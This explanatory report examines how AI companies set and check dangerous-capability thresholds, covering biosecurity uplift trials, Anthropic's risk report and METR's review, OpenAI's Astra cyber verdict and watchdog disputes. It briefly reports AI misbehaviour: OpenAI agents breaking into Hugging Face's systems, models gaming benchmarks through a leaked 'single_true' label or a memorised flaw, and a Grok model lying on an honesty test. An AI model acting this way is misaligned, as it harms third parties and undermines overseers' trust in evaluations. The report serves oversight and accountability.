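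Early trials tested whether AI helped people write plans for biological attacks, and found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review paper, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage that was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Both studies used models that are now very old.

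Anthropic ran its own trial in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute found no published trial of this kind from the other six companies it checked.

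Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study of work done entirely on a computer. Fifty-seven novices, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds and 10 from fields such as English and philosophy, worked on eight sets of biology tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

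The results were different for laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no lab experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus, and participants received instruction only in safety and how to use AI. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no access to AI tools, which is close to the baselines that OpenAI and Google chose. Staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

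The results of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) surprised many experts. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and tended to get further through the steps of each. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

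This is the best public evidence on the threshold, but it doesn't prove that AI gives no meaningful help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of around 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report its predictions as 12% and 27%. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

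The evidence has also aged quickly. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a step right that they could do at a computer before starting the lab work. Lab notebooks showed that only 29 of them had gone on to use an approach that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The hands-on work may therefore have been less of a barrier than it seemed, and bad advice from the models may have caused some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

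Repeating the trial is slow. A member of the team wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The team member still argues for a trial about every six months, because quicker tests can no longer show whether a model is dangerous. Companies used to rule out danger partly by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but AI models now outperform experts on most of them.

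### How much help is too much?

Even if everyone agreed that a model made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would be unclear whether that counted as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's threshold or "significant" help under Anthropic's, because neither company's wording is specific enough. Larkfield's threshold is a 3.5-fold increase. If lab success were a fair guide to attacks, both 1.4 and the top of the trial's range would fall below it.

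A team at Amazon has shown that a company can settle this beforehand. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans on paper, covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. One group had an unreleased model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

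The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team retested it.

An outsider can trace that decision from rule to result, which is rare. The 10% figure is harder to trace, because the paper doesn't derive it from any level of harm that Amazon would accept. A ten-point gain on a hopeless plan may also matter less than a two-point gain on one that nearly works. A secondary test is closer to Larkfield's method. It compares the experts' estimates of success with how often known real-world attempts led to attacks.

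### A threshold for the sake of having one

Some thresholds had very little basis. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included one for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint", which only prompts more testing and faster preparation.

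Anthropic's changelog explains that the company had used these capabilities as a trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It had since concluded that the capabilities, at the levels it first chose, did not require the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic deserves credit for recording this, since few companies explain where any of their thresholds came from. Setting a provisional threshold was also reasonable, because nobody knew much about the risk in 2023, and even a threshold in roughly the wrong place made the company test for it. But readers can't tell a provisional threshold from one based on years of research unless the company labels them. They need to know which is which, partly because a company should feel much freer to move a provisional one.

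### Is the science too young for numbers?

The companies reply that nobody can yet be as precise as their critics want. Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety buffer in its testing. It dropped that figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, for much the same reason. OpenAI describes its decisions about thresholds as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 report that it was also difficult to identify a precise target for how robust safeguards should be.

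The trials give this reply considerable support. Specialists expected far more people to finish the Active Site tasks than did, and the trial's results were consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a doubling of success. A company that multiplied guesses like these together could produce a figure that looked exact but was wrong by a factor of a hundred. Governments have found a number that is easy to measure, the computing power used to train a model, but it is only a rough proxy for danger.

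Still, the reply is a better excuse for some of the missing numbers than for others. The number of attempts and the chance of success are estimates, and weak science is a good reason to give them as wide ranges. But no experiment can determine how many expected deaths a company should accept, so a company can choose and state its tolerance without waiting for better science. Immature science is also a poor reason for OpenAI to leave out estimates it says it already makes, although the company might have other reasons, such as security.

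A company could object that a tolerance is meaningless if nobody can measure whether a model exceeds it. As a short-term compromise, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm in words and putting a number only on its probability, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This probability is still hard to measure, but people outside the company could at least argue about whether 10% is too high.

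Anthropic's current policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm by users significantly more likely. Such an argument can include evidence that no single number would capture, but this makes the threshold harder to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The METR post makes the more modest suggestion that companies work out in advance which trial results would require safeguards. It gives the example of a 15 percentage point gain, a larger effect that a future trial might find. A company could publish a trigger like that now, before anyone knows the next trial's results.

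## Does the published evidence support the verdict on a model?

Once a company has set a threshold, it has to decide whether each new model has crossed it. The safeguards depend on this verdict, so a carefully chosen threshold does little good if the company misjudges the model. To check the verdict, an outsider needs to see both the evidence and how the company reasoned from it.

### What the companies publish with a verdict

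Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to cover all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models did. Anthropic must explain how it chose its threat models and describe each one, present the evidence on what each AI model can do, and describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work. From this, it must assess the risk that remains under each threat model, discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, and say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

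A report that did all this would put most of the chain in one document. Readers would also know who was responsible for the verdict, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. Anthropic may redact passages but must disclose that it has done so. An outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review, but the blogger Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

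OpenAI publishes its verdicts mainly in system cards. The table compares Anthropic's requirements with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

| | Anthropic's risk reports, as its policy requires | OpenAI's system card for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All public models and some internal ones | One model, with related products added later |
| Threat models | A description of each | Outlines for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, without the detailed biological scenarios |
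| Test results | Results for every model covered | Results for Astra, many beside an "indicative threshold" |
| Safeguards | A description, with a discussion of how well they work | A summary of a longer internal report |
| Remaining risk | An assessment for each threat model | A judgment that the safeguards are sufficient for release |

The card has many test results but less information on how much risk remains. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the card also left out the risk tiers that OpenAI's governance framework calls for, though OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Google DeepMind says that its safety reports give its full evaluation results and safeguard plans, and that its model cards summarize them.

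### Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new rules. It rated four risks as low or very low. Anthropic later raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a long-standing gap in a safeguard, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. The February report's section on automated research is the best place to test whether the evidence supports the verdict, because METR reviewed it claim by claim.

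AI systems that can do research by themselves could speed up technical progress so much that they upset the global balance of power or people lose control of them. Anthropic rated this risk very low. It argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was far from automating all of AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it is the field the company understands best. A model that could not automate AI research presumably could not automate weapons research either.

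Most of the tests gave this argument little support. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6, which the designer of the tests had chosen by judgment. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below that threshold. The model solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average, which is some evidence of its limits. Anthropic also estimated that AI progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

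That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. Staff said that the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know the organization well enough to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

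### What METR found in the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives survey details that Anthropic's report left out. The most reassuring answer available to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, or at one in a thousand, and the published result would have been the same, so the survey can't support a rating of "very low".

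The wording may also have biased people toward reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem and was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had learned from running controlled trials with software developers.

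Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had on reflection become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to correct their answer.

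One of those five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The missing answer matters because the survey had only 16 participants, and this person was one of only five whose answers had pointed toward higher risk.

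METR also disputed the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic did not explicitly justify treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, although METR thought the idea was probably right. A model could also be dangerous well before it automated all research. Progress could become much faster if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's threshold covers models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that fully automate it, but the report's argument was mostly about full automation.

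### Why METR agreed anyway

METR (2026) concluded in its May summary that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed only because of what had emerged since the model's release: the results of its own tests of the model, and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating an important field of research.

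The verdict was probably right, but an outsider couldn't have known that from the report. The later evidence doesn't make up for that gap, because a company has to decide on safeguards before it sees the results of months of public use. Public use is also a weak check on this risk, since much of the acceleration would happen inside AI companies, where the public can't see it.

METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one person had not directly answered and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR therefore withdrew two objections. It kept its significant objections to the reasoning, because the corrections would make the account of the survey accurate without adding any evidence about the model.

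METR had been more satisfied with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) thought some of that report's supporting claims were weak, but found its evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR had read an unredacted copy, as it had for a pilot review (METR, 2025). The section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests and survey material, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. A report without redactions can therefore still omit evidence that readers need.

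### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

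OpenAI published no test scores with its August announcement, which described the evidence in much less detail than Anthropic's section on automated research did. But OpenAI was making a much weaker claim, which needs less support.

"Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof. The company treats a model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise, which makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than an unnecessary precaution. Larkfield could write its rule like this:

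*add the safeguard if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold > cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it would prevent*

Suppose the safeguard would cost Larkfield $1 million in delays and prevent an expected $50 million of harm if the model has crossed the threshold. Larkfield should add it whenever the chance that the model has crossed is above 2%, even if it probably hasn't. OpenAI gave no such figure, so outsiders can't tell how low the chance must be for OpenAI to consider the danger ruled out.

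The rule also determines what kind of evidence a company needs. Anthropic's survey would be useless at Larkfield's 2% cutoff, because the survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. Anthropic had used a more cautious rule in 2025. In its bioweapons planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. This was below Anthropic's listed threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them based on the evidence as a whole.

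### What followed the Astra verdict

In response to its first verdict, OpenAI quickly paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Some of that delay came from a separate two-week pause in certain training runs, which OpenAI imposed after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

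In the same post, OpenAI changed its verdict from "cannot rule out" to a belief that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. This time it published a good deal of evidence:

- **A browser:** Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
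- **An operating system:** Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a well-defended system and used one to gain greater control over it.
- **Outside tests:** Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

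The experts in OpenAI's tests supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or guidance, which matches the threshold's requirement that the model work without human help. The evidence is less convincing on the requirement for "many" systems, since these tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results also seem to conflict with the claim that Astra can defeat well-defended targets. This may be because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

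This is ample support for "cannot rule out" and reasonable, though incomplete, support for "meets". The choice between them made little difference to what OpenAI had to do, because it had already begun strengthening its safeguards in August. Outsiders still can't examine the attacks, since OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details while the flaws might remain unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it should weaken as the software's makers fix the flaws.

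### Tests that no longer register gains

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a much stronger model would get the same score.

Saturation mainly weakens verdicts that a risk is low. If a model fails an easy hacking test, the company has some reason to think it can't manage harder attacks. Once every model passes, the company can no longer use the test to rule anything out and needs a harder test or another kind of evidence. Anthropic turned to its staff survey after most of its tests had saturated. According to Webull (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk from automated research as low, but Anthropic said it was less confident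 than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

High scores can also come from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to complete the attack. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

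OpenAI is replacing some of its biology tests too. One gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing how many were correct. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that only one was correct, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and reported it when it retired the test. Three of the four newer tests use unpublished laboratory data, which models are less likely to have seen in training, but keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from rerunning those tests.

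Anthropic's current policy includes a test for automated research that doesn't rely on task scores. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

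Doubling the speed of research is different from doubling the productivity of researchers, which Anthropic's staff already reported in February. More productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power, for example. By August, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This measure can't saturate like a test, but it may register a change only after it is under way. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs, such as spending on the inputs to AI research.

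### Judgments that nobody can rerun

OpenAI's verdict on Astra's biological and chemical abilities shows what its "holistic judgment" means for an outsider. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. It reports each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer.

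| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the thresholds on two of the four tests as measured, and on three with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI said that two of the tests, the multiple-choice one and the one on unpublished procedures, may be saturated. Without them, Astra passed one of the two remaining tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached its "High" threshold, and said that further laboratory trials might change this. The decision seems sensible, but OpenAI didn't say how many tests a model has to pass, so even with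 every score, readers can't work out what result would have changed the verdict.

The thresholds depend partly on judgment. For three of its four tests of more advanced biological abilities, OpenAI set provisional thresholds using a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. Astra did not reach any of these thresholds.

There is a case for judging the evidence as a whole. A fixed formula would have accepted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but people who read the transcripts saw that memory had inflated it. Anthropic could also reasonably argue that scoring 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6 did not make its model a researcher. But the company had chosen that threshold in advance as the point above which the test could no longer rule out the danger. When the model exceeded it, Anthropic relied on other evidence to reach the same reassuring verdict,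 without explaining how much weight each piece carried.

METR could examine that decision only because it had the survey questions and could ask Anthropic about the follow-up. It recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "less than 1%".

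## Can an outsider tell whether the promised safeguards were applied?

When a company decides that a model needs safeguards, an outsider should be able to check that they were in place when the model came out. Some safeguards are easy to test, because anyone can send a public model a request it should refuse. But outsiders can't see who has access without filters or what the company's monitoring catches, so they depend on the company's own account of these.

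The table sorts five cases from 2025 and 2026 by what got in the way of checking.

| Cause | Case | What the company had promised | What outsiders couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Extra safeguards for a model rated High for cyberattacks | Whether the rule has a second condition |
| Missing record | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | To assess models using risk tiers and publish details | Which tiers the models were in |
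| Disputed scope | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test | Whether the limit covers coding models |
| Disputed scope | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Which evaluation covered the update |
| Unseen failure | Anthropic, contractor platforms | Biological-weapons filters for everyone except vetted users | That anything was wrong |

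The first four accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. It also advocates stricter rules, so its interpretations need checking as much as the companies' do.

### Ambiguous wording: GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Filtering users' requests would not be enough, because the danger comes from the model.

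The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The system card gave some support to both sides. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, reports that OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

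OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, the safeguards are necessary only when a High cyber rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over extended periods. The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

- **The Midas Project's reading:** if a model is High for cyberattacks, add the safeguards.
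- **OpenAI's reading:** if a model is High for cyberattacks and has long-range autonomy, add the safeguards.

Other readers sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher cites two more analysts who agreed with Calvin.

OpenAI may sincerely have meant the rule to have two conditions. But it published that clarification in the system card released with the model it was excusing, when it could have amended the framework first. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had taken effect in January and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that it lets a company change its plan as needed. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and it seems fair to read OpenAI's rule the same way.

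Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, an outsider still has to ask whether the model had long-range autonomy. Based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability, but it also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

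OpenAI was less cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex than with Astra later in the year. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it accepted the absence of a demonstration as sufficient, even though it could not measure the ability well. In August, it treated Astra as possibly having crossed its highest cyber threshold because it could not rule that out. Applying that rule to GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have required the safeguards on either reading of the framework.

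Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the release. The California Attorney General could investigate afterward, but the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### A missing record: OpenAI's risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. The framework rates models in tiers from 1 to 3, a different scale from the one in the Preparedness Framework. Forlini reported that, as of 14 September, OpenAI had not published a tier for any of its three major releases since then: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that this broke SB 53.

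The framework's text only partly supports the accusation. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to reviewing the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish each model's tier. The framework doesn't attach particular safeguards to particular tiers either, although Fortune reported that it did. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to assign.

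Still, it is odd to publish the details of a tiered assessment without the tier, which is its obvious result. Readers can work out Astra's tier in two of the four categories. The description of Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI believed Astra met. The description of Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons closely matches the High threshold, which OpenAI treated Astra as having reached.

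The main gap is loss of control. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. It tracks AI self-improvement, which overlaps with loss of control but leaves out much of what these tiers cover. An outsider therefore can't tell which tier OpenAI put Astra in, or whether it assigned one. This omission is serious in a year when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

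OpenAI maintains that it complied with the law. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had made the same point when it published the newer document, which it described as applying relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. This explains why the system cards use the older scale, but not why they couldn't also include ratings for the three categories that have tiers, or a note that OpenAI considered a rating impracticable for one of them.

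OpenAI could have ended most of this dispute by publishing a short table. The Attorney General and the courts would decide whether the law requires one, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Astra's system card summarizes the safeguards, and the missing tiers are not evidence that OpenAI left any safeguards out.

### Disputed scope: xAI and Google

xAI's promise was the easiest of the five to check. As Gallagher describes it, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. An outsider needed only to compare two published numbers.

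xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply, because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, since they act on computer systems and don't just answer questions. xAI does have half a point. A general test of lying may be a poor guide to how a coding agent will behave. But that is a reason to give coding models a different test, and to write the exception into the framework before one of them fails. As Gallagher reports the rule, it covered any model.

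The Midas Project classifies this case as "ignoring the rules". A more charitable label is "disputed scope", since xAI gave a reason, but xAI gave that reason only after the score. If the framework had no exception for coding models, xAI broke a commitment that was fully traceable from limit to result.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the share of lies if, as she says, it fell just below the limit. With that release xAI kept its promise by a single percentage point. Few people would call a model safe because it lies only 49% of the time, so the limit could be both checkable and inadequate.

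No regulator could have ruled on Grok Code Fast 1, because SB 53 took effect about four months after the model's release. xAI had made a similar promise at Seoul, but it was voluntary, so xAI was left to judge its own exception.

Google's case concerns which model an evaluation covers. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

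That comparison somewhat exaggerates the update's effect. Part of the gap may come from Deep Think being a special reasoning mode, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Still, a jump of more than 50 points is large enough for an outsider to ask whether Google ran new tests.

When The Midas Project asked, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

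The timing is suggestive, but it isn't proof. Whether the underlying model was the same also matters less than it seems, because the commitment, as quoted, depends on how much performance improved. A large improvement would call for new evaluations either way. If Google ran them before launch, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders can't tell because the company published no such evaluations at the time.

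Google could have settled the matter by naming the underlying model and giving the date of the evaluation that covered it. People using Deep Think had no reliable way to find out either, since a company can change the model behind a product without changing anything users see.

### An unseen failure: Anthropic's filters

In the other four cases, an outsider could find reason for suspicion in public documents, but Anthropic's filters failed for eleven months without leaving any public trace.

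When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic says these included measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks related to CBRN weapons. The main measures are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers, but says "We manually vet these users", checking whether their organization is legitimate, whether they comply with Anthropic's policies and how they protect information.

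In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page and labels non-binding, the company called the vetting a "compensating control" for cases in which it relaxes the other safeguards. The plans also describe four layers of defense: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterward, and detection of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Each layer was supposed to catch what the previous ones had missed.

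Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

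The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the monitoring that should have caught what the filters missed. The remaining layer was access control, which Anthropic had left to outside vendors. By Anthropic's own account, many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer, who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

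So one flag defeated several layers at once. This kind of failure is easy to miss when a company reports how strong its filters are. Zvi remarked that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had avoided them entirely rather than found a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside researchers to look for jailbreaks, but a researcher attacking the public version of Claude would have found the filters running normally.

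The effect on risk can be large even if the gap is small. The hypothetical company Larkfield estimated 38 expected deaths a year without a filter and 3.8 with a filter that stops nine in ten attempts, against a tolerance of five. If the filter doesn't run on a tenth of those attempts, 19% of them get through instead of 10%:

*(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.19*

Expected deaths then rise to 7.2 a year, over the limit, although every test of the filter would still show that it stops nine in ten.

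### What Anthropic's review can establish

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

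This is decent evidence that nobody used the gap to build a weapon, and Anthropic notes that the conversations were mostly short. But the result depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which staff could estimate by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. It also depends on Anthropic's staff having judged the 62 correctly, and nobody outside the company has the transcripts.

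Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also changed the rating for known chemical and biological weapons in its February risk report from very low to low. It had published that report while the gap was open, without considering the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

That correction is unusually honest, and it shows that any risk report could describe safeguards that aren't fully in place. In February, a careful reader could have traced Anthropic's rating to a threat model and a set of safeguards, and would have had no reason to doubt that the safeguards were running everywhere. Anthropic itself didn't know it was breaking the commitment.

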